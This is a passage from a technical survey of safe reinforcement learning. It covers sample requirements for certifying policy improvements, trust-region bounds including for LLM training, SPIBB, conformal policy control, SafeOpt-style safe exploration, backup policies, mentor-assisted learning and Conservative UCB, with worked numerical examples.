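apart from a small extra term for the range of the weights. If the operator already knows the incumbent's value, certifying a gain of Δ requires this penalty to be no larger than Δ, which gives

n ≈ 2β · ln(1/δ) / Δ².

For Δ = δ = 0.05, this is about 4,800 records at β = 2 and 48,000 at β = 20. The range term adds less than 2%. With that many records, a candidate whose true gain is exactly Δ passes about half the time, because its estimate is as likely to be too low as too high. Using four times as many records raises its chance of passing to at least 95%.

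The formula describes a worst case. Suppose the music service stopped recommending song B and recommended song A every time, which would raise the policy's value by 0.02. The weights are 1.25 for A and 0 for B, and the formula gives about 18,700 records. But the two policies mostly make the same recommendations, and the operator can estimate the gain directly by averaging (w − 1) · r, which cancels the part they share. The variance is then about 0.105, and about 1,600 records are enough.

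If the new policy takes half this step, recommending A 90% of the time, its gain and the standard error of its estimated gain both halve, so the test still needs 1,600 records to prove an improvement. For single decisions, a smaller step saves data when the test allows some loss. If the service accepts a value up to 0.01 below the current policy's, the full step needs about 700 records and the half step about 390.

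The case for small steps is stronger when decisions come in sequences, because an episode's weight is the product of the ratios for its decisions. If the weight of a 20-decision episode must not exceed 2, and every decision has the same cap, no single ratio may exceed 1.035. For an episode of 1,000 decisions, the cap is 1.0007.

### Bounding a change over many decisions

Another line of work bounds the harm from a change by how often the old and new policies differ, which avoids multiplying weights. Kakade and Langford proved the best-known early bound of this kind in 2002 for conservative policy iteration, which mixes a small share of a new policy into the old one.

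The argument is simplest for episodes of H decisions. Suppose the candidate chose the action at just one of the states the incumbent visits, and the incumbent made all later decisions. The expected total reward would change by some amount. Adding these amounts for every state visited in the episode gives a predicted gain L, which the operator can estimate from the incumbent's records with one weight per decision.

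This prediction leaves out one effect: the candidate's earlier actions lead to different states, where its choices may be worse. Suppose the candidate changes at most a share d of the decisions in any state, and no single action raises or lowers the expected total reward by more than A. By step t, the two policies have reached different states in at most a share (t − 1) · d of episodes. In those episodes, the prediction for that step is wrong by at most 4dA. Summing over all steps gives

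value of π ≥ value of π0 + L − 2H(H − 1) · d² · A.

The predicted gain grows in proportion to d and the penalty in proportion to d², so a step in a promising direction is always an improvement if it is small enough, but it may have to be tiny. Suppose total reward lies between 0 and 1, A is 1, an episode has 20 decisions, and L is 0.2d. The largest guaranteed gain is then only 0.000013, at d = 0.00013. The actual gain may be far larger, because the bound assumes that every changed decision leads to the worst possible state.

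Schulman and colleagues turned the idea into a practical training method in 2015 with trust region policy optimization (TRPO). As *Generalized Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) formulates it, TRPO maximizes the predicted gain under a fixed limit on the largest difference between the two policies in any state. The limit can instead apply to the Kullback–Leibler divergence, another measure of the distance between two distributions, because the square of the difference, d², is at most half of that divergence. In *Smoothing Policies and Safe Policy Gradients* (2019), Papini and colleagues judge that TRPO is very efficient but "cannot be considered safe", because it is derived from the bound through a series of approximations.

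The penalty also grows with the square of the horizon, which matters for language models because each generated token is a decision. At 1,000 tokens, the factor 2H(H − 1) is already about 2 million. *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2025) considers this growth acceptable for control tasks of about 100 steps, but finds that the classical bounds guarantee no improvement at the scale of modern language models. The bounds depend on the largest divergence in a sequence. Proximal policy optimization, a widely used training method, clips each token's probability ratio separately, which does not control that divergence. The paper derives tighter bounds and excludes from the update every sequence that exceeds the limit.

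Two papers from 2026 refine the limit. *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* derives a bound that uses the average divergence instead of the largest and is tighter for long responses. *Beyond Uniform Token-Level Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* sets stricter limits for early tokens, because a change there affects everything that follows. It also limits the change accumulated so far in the sequence.

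The operator has to estimate the predicted gain L, treated as known so far, from a finite sample. Safe policy gradient methods, such as that of Papini and colleagues, therefore set the step size and the number of records together. As a simplified example, suppose the value is a smooth function of the policy's parameters with curvature at most K, and the estimated gradient has length g and an error of at most e. A step of the best length then guarantees a gain of (g − e)² / (2K). If e is half of g, the guaranteed gain is a quarter of what an exact gradient would give. If e is as large as g, no step is guaranteed to improve the policy, and the operator must collect more data. Since e shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of records, a gradient half as long takes four times as many records to estimate with the same relative error, so improvement requires more data as the policy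 approaches an optimum.

Such guarantees can require a lot of data even for the first step. On a grid of 16 squares, Thomas and colleagues found that conservative policy iteration needed more than the roughly 1,400 episodes in their comparison to make a single change. Taking many small steps using one fixed data set does not help either. In *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping*, Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes (2017) observe that such steps eventually reach the policy that looks best in those data, as an unrestricted search would.

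### Keeping the incumbent where records are thin

SPIBB, a method from Laroche and colleagues, limits how much the policy can change for each state-action pair, based on how often that pair occurs in the records. It fits a model of the environment to the records and searches for the best policy in that model. If a pair occurs fewer than N times, the new policy must give the action the same probability in that state as the current policy does.

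Suppose in one state the incumbent takes four actions 50%, 30%, 15% and 5% of the time, and the records contain 100 visits to this state. With N = 10, the last action has only about five records, so it keeps its 5%, however high its estimated value. The other 95% goes to whichever of the first three actions has the highest estimated value.

A theorem limits how much worse than the incumbent the new policy can be. In the form that Simão, Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2020), in *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy*, give, the shortfall is with probability at least 1 − δ no more than

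ζ = [4V / (1 − γ)] · √((2/N) · ln(2Sk · 2^S / δ)) − G.

Here S is the number of states, k the number of actions, V the largest possible value, and G the model's predicted gain. The discount factor γ, which is below 1, reduces the weight of later rewards, and 1/(1 − γ) acts as the horizon. For a fixed V, the first term grows only linearly with this horizon, whereas the amount of data needed for importance sampling can grow exponentially.

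The constants are so large, however, that the theorem guarantees nothing at the thresholds Laroche and colleagues used, so the evidence for small thresholds comes from experiments. Their grid world had 25 states, four actions, γ = 0.95 and values between 0 and 1. With N = 20 and δ = 5%, the first term of ζ is about 128. Lowering it to 0.1 would take about 33 million records of every state-action pair that the new policy may change.

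Laroche and colleagues repeated their finite-state experiments 100,000 times with new random data and examined the worst 1% of the resulting policies. In the grid world, the incumbent scored 0.4 and the best possible policy 0.6. Unrestricted learning beat the incumbent on average but fairly often produced a catastrophic policy, even from large data sets. This happened because the incumbent took some actions so rarely that the data held only one or two examples of them, and a lucky outcome made such an action look excellent. The worst SPIBB policies were no worse than the incumbent, except with a low threshold and only ten episodes.

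In randomly generated environments with 50 states, almost any method could improve a poor current policy, and SPIBB was too cautious when data were scarce. When the current policy was very good, only the SPIBB methods were safe in the worst 1% of runs. A version of SPIBB that used a neural network and approximate counts improved the controller of a simulated helicopter from 10,000 recorded transitions, while standard deep Q-learning made the controller much worse.

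A looser variant may lower the probability of a rarely tried action but may not raise it. The safety theorem no longer holds, but this variant was both safer and better in most of the experiments, because actions that a decent current policy rarely takes tend to be bad. Laroche and colleagues suggest, however, that with repeated deployment it may be better to keep exploring such actions. Once an action's probability drops to zero, it is no longer tried, so one unlucky result could exclude it for good.

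*Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping* (2019) later replaced the hard threshold with a budget for each state. Every change in an action's probability uses up budget in proportion to the uncertainty about that action. Suppose the uncertainty is 0.1 for each of two common actions and 1 for a rare one. With a budget of 0.1, the new policy can move 50% of its decisions from one common action to the other, or about 9% from a common action to the rare one. The guarantee is looser, but Simão and colleagues report that this version safely found better policies.

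All of these methods need the incumbent's probabilities, which are unknown if the incumbent is, for example, a group of doctors. Simão and colleagues prove that the operator can estimate them from the frequencies in the records, which adds an error that shrinks with the square root of the number of episodes. *Decision-Point Guided Safe Policy Improvement* (Sharma, Benac and colleagues, 2024) does not need them during training. It changes the policy only in states where some action has at least N records and an estimated value no lower than the incumbent's, and leaves every other state to the incumbent. The error bound does not grow with the number of states, and a clinician can review the few changes that result. Evaluating the finished policy still requires the incumbent's probabilities or a silent trial, in which the policy makes recommendations that nobody follows.

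*Policy Learning with Abstention* applies a similar idea to single decisions between two treatments. The algorithm finds the policy with the highest estimated value, collects other policies that look nearly as good, and uses their disagreements with it to decide where to abstain and leave the decision to the incumbent. A larger bonus for abstaining leaves more decisions to the incumbent. The algorithm tries five bonuses from 0 to 0.20, starting with the smallest, and returns the first policy whose estimated gain has a lower bound above zero, with a Bonferroni correction for the five tests.

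In more than 2,000 simulated repetitions with δ = 5%, the algorithm kept its error rate at or below 5%. With at least 1,000 records, it found an improvement more often than two versions of Thomas and colleagues' 2015 method and a search without abstention. With 500 records or fewer, the search without abstention did better. The theory assumes the records come from a policy that gives each treatment at least a minimum probability in every case, and the error bound grows with the inverse square of that minimum.

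### Setting the step from a risk limit

An operator usually knows what rate of violations is acceptable but not which ratio cap or divergence limit would produce it. Finding the right setting by trial and error would mean running policies that have not passed a test. Prinster and colleagues developed conformal policy control to find the cap from the current policy's records.

The method starts with an incumbent that meets the risk limit and a candidate trained in any way. Between them it defines a family of clipped policies,

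πβ(a | x) ∝ min(π(a | x), β · π0(a | x)).

Clipping caps each action's probability at β times its probability under the current policy, then rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose a medical assistant's current policy gives short answers 80% of the time and detailed answers 20%, while the candidate policy gives detailed answers 90% of the time. False claims appear in 2% of short answers and 10% of detailed ones.

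| Cap β | Detailed answers | Violation rate | Largest weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.125 | 20% | 3.6% | 1.0 |
| 0.25 | 33% | 4.7% | 1.7 |
| 0.5 | 50% | 6.0% | 2.5 |
| 1 | 67% | 7.3% | 3.3 |
| 4.5 | 90% | 9.2% | 4.5 |

The lowest cap reproduces the incumbent and the highest reproduces the candidate. With a risk limit of 6%, the operator could set the cap β to 0.5. Rescaling can raise the final importance weight above β, and the amount of data needed depends on that final weight. An action the incumbent never takes has zero probability at every cap.

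In practice, the operator has to estimate the violation rates from a set of calibration records. The algorithm starts with the smallest β and gradually raises it. At each value, it reweights the recorded violations and adds one imaginary record with the largest possible weight and the worst possible violation. It stops at the first β where the weighted average exceeds the risk limit and uses the previous value. It never tries larger values, which might pass by chance, and this reduces the bias towards lucky estimates.

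Because of the imaginary record, the algorithm needs a minimum amount of data even when there are no recorded violations. With a risk limit of 5%, that minimum is 19 records if all weights are 1, and about 380 if the largest weight is 20. Certifying a gain of 0.05 with high probability took 48,000 records at the same largest weight. The algorithm needs far fewer because it only has to keep the average violation rate below the limit and guarantees nothing about reward.

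The theorem puts the expected violation at no more than

r + max(r, B − r) · s,

where r is the risk limit and B the worst possible violation. The term s measures instability: it is the average relative change in the chosen β when one record replaces another. For r = 5%, B = 1 and s = 2%, the bound is 6.9%, so the guarantee can be noticeably weaker than the stated limit.

The theorem also requires exact weights, which over several rounds are too much to compute because they involve every possible order of the records. Prinster and colleagues instead treat all past policies as a single mixture and estimate the largest weight from a sample, so the theorem does not strictly cover their experiments. The theorem further assumes that the distribution of contexts, such as patients' questions, is stable. Prinster and colleagues write that if it shifts, the operator may have to recalibrate or accept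 some excess risk.

Deploying a clipped policy requires no retraining. The system can draw an answer from the candidate, accept it with probability min(1, β · π0/π), and otherwise draw again. In the medical example with β = 0.5, it accepts every short answer and 11% of the detailed ones, so it needs five draws per answer on average. Clipping can make partial use of a candidate that would fail a test like that of Thomas and colleagues, which can only approve or reject the candidate as a whole.

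Prinster and colleagues tested the method on several tasks where the learner chooses its own data. In one, the learner chose which records to label from three data sets, on robot arms, aircraft wings and medical spending, with a risk limit of 20%. The method kept violations within the limit while prediction error fell, in some cases below that of the unrestricted learner, though the constraints were artificial. In a two-dimensional optimization task with a limit of 40%, a standard constrained optimizer exceeded the limit at all three settings tested. With conformal control added, the same optimizer stayed below the limit and found solutions that were about as good or slightly better.

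The most demanding task imitated the design of biological molecules. A language model with 14 million parameters proposed sequences of 32 symbols, and certain pairs of neighbouring symbols made a sequence infeasible, much as some proteins cannot be produced in a laboratory. Without control, the share of infeasible proposals quickly rose above 80% over 20 rounds of training. Conformal control limited this share while the scores continued to improve. With risk limits above 60%, the final results were slightly better than without control, probably because the model wasted fewer evaluations on infeasible sequences. But a limit above 60% is very loose, and each violation wasted only one evaluation. The advantage may not carry over to a clinic or a power plant, where the limit would have to be far lower.

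## Which improvements stay out of reach, and what would bring them within reach?

A limit on exploration can delay an improvement or rule it out permanently. If the incumbent policy takes an action 1% of the time, the operator needs many records to judge that action but will eventually have enough. If no approved policy may ever take the action, waiting will not produce those records. The total reward lost to a delay is finite, whereas a system that can never make the improvement loses the same amount of reward in every round it runs.

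The music service could try song C because its operator knew in advance how little harm a bad recommendation could do. An operator who does not know a limit on the harm needs some other knowledge before approving a trial.

### Why safe exploration needs prior knowledge

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) illustrates the difficulty with a problem called "Heaven or Hell". A learner has two actions. One leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and the learner cannot know beforehand which is which. Whatever rule it uses, it has at least a 50% chance of picking the wrong action in one of the two possible worlds.

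Suppose there is also a familiar action that earns a reward of 0.6 per round and keeps the choice open, while Heaven gives 1 per round and Hell gives 0. A learner that must stay safe will repeat the familiar action forever. It earns 0.4 less per round than it would in Heaven, and further experience with the familiar action never reduces that loss.

Penalties for unsafe behaviour do not prevent harm during learning. Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) point out in *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces* that a learner has to break a constraint enough times for the penalty to affect its estimates.

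The problem disappears if the learner can recover from every mistake, as much of the theory assumes. Plaut and colleagues criticise a less obvious version of that assumption, which compares the learner only with the best policy from the state it has already reached. By that measure, a learner that has entered Hell performs optimally, because every action there is equally bad. If mistakes can be permanent, the learner needs either prior knowledge, such as a known safe policy, or outside help.

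### A safe set that grows outward

A learner can begin exploring safely if it has a known safe starting point and some knowledge of how quickly rewards can change. *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Gotovos and colleagues, 2015) builds an algorithm called SafeOpt on these two assumptions. In each round the learner picks one setting, such as a therapy or the parameters of a policy, from a finite list and sees a noisy reward. Every setting it tries must have an expected reward of at least h, the safety threshold. Berkenkamp (2016) extended SafeOpt to several constraints, so that engineers can tune a real robot without trying unsafe parameters.

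The operator supplies at least one setting that is already known to be safe, called the seed. The operator also supplies a slope limit, which is the most that the expected reward can change per unit of distance between settings. To turn noisy measurements into estimates, SafeOpt uses a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over smooth functions that gives a mean and a standard deviation for every setting. Each round then has four steps:

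1. For each setting, compute a confidence interval from the mean and standard deviation, and keep only the part that overlaps with earlier intervals. The interval can therefore shrink but never widen.
2. Add a new setting to the safe set if, for some setting already in it, the lower end of the interval minus the slope limit times the distance between the two is at least h.
3. Within the safe set, find the settings that might be the best one, and the settings that might enlarge the safe set if their reward turned out to be at the top of their interval.
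4. Try whichever of these has the widest interval.

Settings near the edge of the safe set often perform poorly, but measuring them may allow new settings to be certified as safe. Sui and colleagues compared SafeOpt with a simpler method that always tries the certified setting with the highest upper bound. On 100 random functions, with 100 starting points each, the simpler method did worse on average and sometimes got stuck because it neglected the poor settings at the edge. A method with no safety restriction found better settings than any SafeOpt could reach, but some of its trials fell below the safety threshold.

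The SafeOpt theorem guarantees, with probability at least 1 − δ, both that every setting the learner tries is safe and that after a finite number of rounds it identifies a setting whose reward is within ε of the best *reachable* one. A setting is reachable if a chain of safe settings leads to it from the seed, and the learner can use each setting to certify that the next is safe even though it knows rewards only to within ε. The number of rounds grows with the number of reachable settings and at least as fast as 1/ε², so learning may be slow even inside the reachable set. The learner never explores settings outside that set.

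Here δ covers all rounds at once, so the risk does not add up from round to round as it does in the cycle of Thomas and colleagues. The price is a very wide interval. It extends κ standard deviations to each side of the mean, where

κ² = 2B + 300 · I · ln³(t/δ).

B limits how rough the reward function can be, t is the round number, and I is the most information that t measurements could provide about the function. For B = 1, I = 5 and δ = 5%, κ is about 810 after 100 rounds. With intervals that wide, certifying even one new setting could take an enormous number of measurements.

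### A better region beyond an unsafe gap

Suppose an operator can set a fan's speed anywhere from 0 to 10. A performance score combines airflow with smooth running, and a score below 1 means the fan shakes badly enough to damage itself. The true score, which the operator does not know, is 1 at speed 0, rises steadily to 3 at speed 2, and falls steadily to 0 at speed 5, where the fan resonates. It then rises to 5 at speed 10. The fan is safe at speeds up to 4 and from 6 upwards, but not in between.

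The incumbent setting is speed 2, and the operator knows that the score cannot change by more than 2 per unit of speed. For simplicity, assume that measurements have no noise. The score at speed 2 is 3, which is 2 above the threshold, so every speed within 2 / 2 = 1 unit of speed 2 must be safe. The learner can then try speed 3 and repeat the calculation from there.

| Trial | Speed | Score | Safe distance | New upper edge of the safe set |
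|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 3 | 2 | 0.5 | 3.5 |
| 3 | 3.5 | 1.5 | 0.25 | 3.75 |
| 4 | 3.75 | 1.25 | 0.125 | 3.875 |

Each trial halves the remaining distance to speed 4, and the safe set never extends past it. If the learner could estimate scores only to within 0.1, the edge would stop at 3.9. SafeOpt correctly identifies speed 2 as the best reachable setting, with a score of 3. Speed 10 would score 5, so the operator loses 2 points in every period, however long the fan runs.

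A correct slope limit, however exact, can never certify a speed on the far side of an unsafe gap. If a measurement at one speed certifies another speed as safe, it also certifies every speed in between, because those are closer, and here that would include the unsafe ones. With two or more dials, there may be a safe way around the gap that the learner can follow.

Setting the slope limit too low can be dangerous. The true score changes by 1 per unit of speed. If the operator assumed a limit of 0.5, they would certify every speed up to 6 after the first measurement, including the whole resonant range. A limit that is too high keeps the fan safe but makes each step smaller. *Information-Theoretic Safe Exploration with Gaussian Processes* criticises the slope limit as an additional critical parameter that the user has to set, and proposes a method that relies on the Gaussian process directly.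 Sui and colleagues also allow this variant. Relying on the Gaussian process directly replaces the assumption about slopes with one about which settings resemble each other.

The gap also depends on the threshold. If the operator could tolerate a score of −0.5, the same procedure would get the learner past speed 5 after three measurements. Some improvements are out of reach only because the operator cannot accept a moderate loss on the way to them.

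### Getting there and back

SafeOpt can try any certified setting next, but a robot has to travel to a new state and may not be able to leave it. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2016) therefore adds two conditions to the safety certificate. The robot may enter a new state only if nearby measurements certify it as safe, one move from the current safe set leads there, and a path through certified states leads back. The paper assumes that the robot knows where each move leads but not, in advance, which moves are safe.

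Their theorem has the same form as SafeOpt's. With probability at least 1 − δ, the robot takes no unsafe action and eventually explores everything it can safely reach and return from. A valley with safe ground but no way out stays unexplored, even if it is the best place on the map.

Turchetta and colleagues tested the method in simulation on a map of a 120-by-70-metre area of Mars, with a hill too steep for the rover and a crater it could enter but not leave. Over 525 iterations, the full method explored more than 80% of the safely reachable area. A version that checked slopes but not the way back soon got stuck. A version that planned a way back but ignored slopes drove over the crater's rim and attempted an unsafe move. The test used intervals of ±1.4 standard deviations, which are narrower than the theorem requires and were meant to keep the rover safe in each iteration rather than over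 the whole run. If the model is correct, the true value lies below such an interval about 8% of the time.

Moldovan and Abbeel consider the harder case in which the learner is also unsure where its moves lead. They show that a list of safe states and actions is then not enough, so safety has to be a property of the whole policy. A move with a 1% chance of breaking the robot may be acceptable once, but a policy that repeats it 200 times has an 87% chance of breaking the robot.

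They also prove that deciding whether any policy meets their return requirement is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every large case in reasonable time. Their method enforces a stricter condition that is easier to compute. This condition rules out every policy that breaks the requirement, but also some that meet it. In one of their grid worlds, the method overestimated the chance of getting stuck by a factor of two. Some improvements therefore stay out of reach because the proof is too hard to compute, even though the learner knows enough to justify them.

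The return requirement can increase exploration. Moldovan and Abbeel simulated a rover for 15,000 steps on a larger area of Mars and measured how much it learned about the terrain by the fall in entropy, a measure of uncertainty. Requiring the rover to be certain of being able to return made safe exploration impossible. Entropy fell by 7,680 when the required probability was 98%, and by 35,975 when it was 70%. With no requirement, entropy fell by only 3,214 because the rover promptly got stuck in a crater.

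### A backup policy that takes over before harm

A learner can try actions whose safety is less certain if another policy can still return the system to safety. In the fan example, a controller that cuts the speed would not help if even a moment of resonance caused damage. But if damage took ten seconds and slowing down took two, the learner could enter the gap briefly and perhaps cross it.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention* (Wagener, Boots and Cheng, 2021) presents a method of this kind called SAILR. The operator must know which states are unsafe and have a backup policy that is very likely to stay safe from the starting state. The backup does not have to earn much reward. In one test, it just brought a robot to a stop.

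When the learner proposes an action, SAILR estimates the probability of reaching an unsafe state if the system takes that action and the backup controls it from then on. If this exceeds the probability when the backup acts immediately by more than a threshold η, the backup takes over. Suppose the backup would fail with a probability of 0.1% and η is also 0.1%. SAILR allows a turn that would raise the probability to 0.15%, but not one that would raise it to 3%. The comparison matters most where the backup is likely to fail. A fixed limit on the probability would keep handing control to the backup there, even though it would probably not prevent the failure, whereas SAILR lets the learner look for something better.

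During training, the learner's episode ends with a penalty whenever the backup takes over, so the learner comes to avoid actions that trigger a takeover. The aim is a policy that is safe without the backup.

A theorem bounds the reward lost to this protection. Let P be the probability that the best policy would trigger a takeover, with later steps given less weight. Apart from training error, the learned policy's total reward falls short of the best policy's by at most 2P times the largest possible total reward. If P is 1%, the loss is at most 2% of that maximum. If the best policy depends on a manoeuvre that the backup always interrupts early, P is close to 1 and the theorem guarantees nothing about reward.

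Small extra risks also add up, because the learner may take a slightly riskier action at every step. With a discount factor of 0.99, a threshold η of 0.1% can raise the total probability of failure by up to ten percentage points.

In simulations by Wagener and colleagues in 2021, SAILR caused far fewer violations during training than standard constrained methods. One version, for a running robot, blocked actions using a simple rule based on the predicted height of part of the robot's body. It caused no violations in training, but the resulting policy was consistently unsafe once the backup was removed. Wagener and colleagues say the likely reason is that the rule blocked every available action in some states. The learner could not avoid the penalty in those states, so entering them could still be worthwhile if it earned enough reward on the way. Having no violations while training with a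 backup is therefore only weak evidence that a policy will be safe without one.

With a backup policy, safety depends on the estimate of which states the backup can still recover from. If that estimate is too optimistic, the backup takes over too late. The estimate matters most in states the backup has rarely visited.

### Exploring from a cautious prior policy

*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* uses the backup policy to guide learning as well as to prevent harm. Its algorithm, SOOPER, starts with a cautious policy that the operator has trained on existing records or in a simulator. This prior policy must meet the safety limit in every environment consistent with what the operator knows. The limit applies to the expected total harm or constraint violations in an episode.

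At each step, SOOPER adds the cost so far to a pessimistic estimate of the future cost if the learner takes its proposed action and the prior policy acts from then on. If the sum is below the limit, the learner may take the action. Otherwise the prior policy takes over. For example, ignoring discounting, if the limit is 10 and the cost so far is 4, the learner may take an action with a pessimistic future cost of 5 but not one with a pessimistic future cost of 7.

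The pessimistic estimate includes a margin for uncertainty about how the environment behaves. If 3 of the 7 points in the example come from that margin, and new data reduce it to 1, the total falls to 9 and the action becomes available. The set of permitted behaviour therefore grows with experience, much like the safe set in SafeOpt.

SOOPER chooses what to try by planning in a learned model of the environment, where it favours actions whose results are uncertain. A simulated episode ends as soon as the prior policy would take over, and the learner then receives, as its final reward, a cautious estimate of the prior policy's future reward. The learner therefore benefits from choosing its own actions only where it predicts more reward than the prior policy would get.

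The paper proves that, with high probability, every episode meets the safety limit, and that the learner converges to the best policy that meets it. It also bounds the regret, which is the reward lost while learning. This result is stronger than SAILR's guarantee, which depends on takeovers becoming rare but includes no condition to ensure that they do. It is also stronger than SafeOpt's guarantee about the best reachable setting.

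The stronger result depends on stronger assumptions. The environment must be smooth, with known limits on how fast it can change, and the learner starts each episode afresh. The prior policy must give some probability to every action, so the support condition holds from the start. The prior policy's expected cost from every state must also be no higher than that of the best safe policy. This last assumption helps ensure that the prior policy stops interrupting the best policy once the uncertainty is gone, but it is hard to check in states that nobody has visited.

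In standard simulated benchmarks, SOOPER was safer and achieved higher reward than competing methods, whether the prior policy came from recorded data or a simulator. It also learned safely on real hardware. These results cover control tasks where the operator can measure the safety cost at every step and restart the system.

### Simulators and learned models

A simulator can provide evidence about the far side of a gap. Suppose a simulator of the fan predicts a score of 4.6 at speed 10, and the operator knows that its error is at most 1. The true score is then at least 3.6, which is above the safety threshold and better than the current score of 3. The operator can approve speed 10 if the fan can get there without lingering at resonant speeds. If the error could be as large as 4, the true score might be as low as 0.6, and the operator could not approve the trial.

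The decision depends on the limit on the simulator's error, which is hard to verify. The operator can compare the simulator with real measurements only at speeds up to 4, and good agreement there is weak evidence about the error at speed 10 unless the same physics applies at both. When SOOPER's prior policy comes from a simulator, the operator likewise has to supply a limit on the difference between simulated and real behaviour. *Who Improves the Robot?* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of self-improving robots, notes that physics simulators reproduce contact and motion only approximately, and that nobody can simply rerun or undo a failed trial in the physical world.

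For linear systems, theory shows how accurate a model has to be. *Near-Optimal Design of Safe Output Feedback Controllers from Noisy Data* (Furieri, Guo and colleagues, 2021) designs a controller from a model fitted to noisy measurements. If the noise is bounded and the model error is small enough, the controller never breaks its constraints, and the performance lost to caution grows roughly in proportion to the error. Halving the error therefore roughly halves the loss, which takes four times as much data if the error falls with the inverse square root of the number of records. If the error is too large, the method may find no controller that is guaranteed to be safe.

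Some systems need only a model of the next step. In 2018, Dalal and colleagues trained a model to predict how an action would change a measured quantity such as temperature. They then changed each proposed action as little as possible to keep the predicted value within its limit. Suppose a room is at 24 degrees with a limit of 25, and each unit of heating adds half a degree. If the learner proposes 4 units, the correction reduces this to 2. In simulated tasks, the learner never broke a constraint during training.

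That record leaves out how Dalal and colleagues obtained the model. They trained it on 1,000 episodes of random actions per task, and those episodes could end in violations. On a real machine, any harm would have occurred before learning officially began. They reply that many industrial systems already have logs from earlier controllers, and a conservative policy that takes over when an alarm goes off. Their approach also assumes that a correction in the next step or two can still prevent harm, so it would not protect a patient from a drug whose side effects appear a month later.

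### Demonstrations and human help

A single demonstration can be enough to cross a gap. Suppose an engineer has already run the fan safely at speed 9 and recorded a score of 4. If the operator adds this speed to the seed, the learner can use the slope limit of 2 to certify every speed from 7.5 to 10. It can then find the score of 5 at its next trial, which it could not have done with any number of extra trials from speed 2.

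For a robot, a demonstration has to show the route as well as the destination. Turchetta and colleagues require a safe path in both directions between any two states in the starting set. A recorded drive to the far side of a ridge and back would meet this condition, but a photograph of a rover there would not. With any such demonstration, someone else has taken the risk of the first trial, and the learner relies on its own machine behaving like the one demonstrated.

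People can also help during learning. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) study a learner that may ask a mentor what to do. In each round some action has a chance of causing a catastrophe, and the goal is to survive all rounds. Even a 99.9% chance of survival per round leaves only a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 rounds. They prove that without further assumptions, any algorithm either asks the mentor constantly or is almost certain to cause a catastrophe. The learner must therefore also be able to generalise from the mentor's answers.

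The 2025 paper by Plaut and colleagues adds the assumption that an answer in one state is also a good guide in similar states, which makes this possible. The learner follows an ordinary learning algorithm in familiar situations and asks the mentor in unfamiliar ones. The mentor then shows the learner what action they would take before the learner acts. The mentor could be a surgeon supervising surgical robots or a backup driver in an autonomous car. The learner needs no initial knowledge of the environment and no resets.

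Over time, the learner's average loss compared with the mentor falls towards zero, and so does the share of rounds in which it asks for help. But both can fall extremely slowly. If n numbers describe a state, the bound on the total loss over T rounds grows as T to the power (2n + 1)/(2n + 2). Halving the bound on the average loss takes 16 times as many rounds when n is 1, and about 4 million times as many when n is 10. The guarantee brings improvements within reach in principle, but it may have no practical value for a system with many sensors.

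Safety now depends on the mentor's judgement and on the measure of similarity. If two patients have similar records but differ in an unrecorded allergy, the learner will treat the second like the first without asking the mentor. The mentor must also be available in time, which is easier to arrange in an operating theatre than in a car at high speed.

The guarantee compares the learner with the mentor, not with the best possible policy, so it does not ensure any improvement on the mentor. Plaut and colleagues describe a 2019 result by Kosoy showing that a learner can go beyond the mentor and approach the best possible reward if the mentor takes only safe actions and has some chance of taking the best one. That result assumes finitely many states and possible environments, and it does not show how a learner could find a good action that the mentor would never take.

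## How much does a performance floor slow learning?

If the operator knows that no action can yield a reward below zero, a performance floor need not permanently rule out any action, because the learner can build up a surplus with the incumbent and then use it to cover a trial. Wu and colleagues calculated how much time and reward the learner gives up this way under their floor, which requires the running total of reward to stay at or above a share 1 − α of the incumbent's expected reward μ0 per round.

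### The exploration budget

The exploration budget is the total expected reward so far minus the floor. Suppose the incumbent always takes the same action, which earns 0.5 per round, and α is 0.1. The floor then rises by 0.45 per round, so each incumbent round adds 0.05 to the budget. Trying an action that earns nothing reduces the budget by 0.45, because the floor still rises, and it takes nine incumbent rounds to add that much.

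Most actions use up less of the budget than this. An action worth 0.4 uses only 0.05 per try, and an action worth 0.6 adds 0.15, three times as much as an incumbent round. A learner that has found a better action therefore soon has more budget than it needs. The difficulty comes at the start, when any untried action might be worthless. As long as the learner has to assume that untried actions are worthless, it can use them in at most a share α of its rounds, whatever the incumbent's reward.

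### Conservative UCB

Wu and colleagues built their algorithm on UCB (upper confidence bound), a standard bandit method that always takes the action whose reward could plausibly be the highest. Their version, Conservative UCB, adds a check on the budget. Each round has four steps:

1. For each alternative action, compute the average observed reward and a confidence interval around it. The width shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√T, where T is the number of times the learner has tried the action. With probability at least 1 − δ, all the intervals are correct in all rounds.
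2. Propose the action whose interval has the highest upper end.
3. Compute a cautious estimate of what the budget would be after taking the proposed action. Incumbent rounds count at their known value μ0. Every other round, including the proposed one, counts at the lower end of its action's interval.
4. If the estimate is zero or more, take the proposed action. Otherwise, take the incumbent action.

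In the example, the estimate for round 10 is 9 × 0.5 + 0 − 10 × 0.45 = 0, so the first trial is in round 10. After one observation, the interval is still so wide that its lower end is zero, which delays the second trial until round 20. The learner therefore explores at a tenth of the usual speed at first.

It speeds up because step 3 revalues past rounds whenever an interval narrows. Suppose the learner has tried an action 100 times and the lower end of its interval rises from 0 to 0.3. The estimated budget then rises by 30, enough for 66 tries of a worthless action.

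Wu and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the algorithm stays above the floor in every round and its regret over n rounds is at most of order

√(nKL) + KL / (αμ0).

Here K is the number of alternative actions and L is a factor that grows only logarithmically with n. The first term is the regret of ordinary UCB, and the second is the extra regret caused by the floor.

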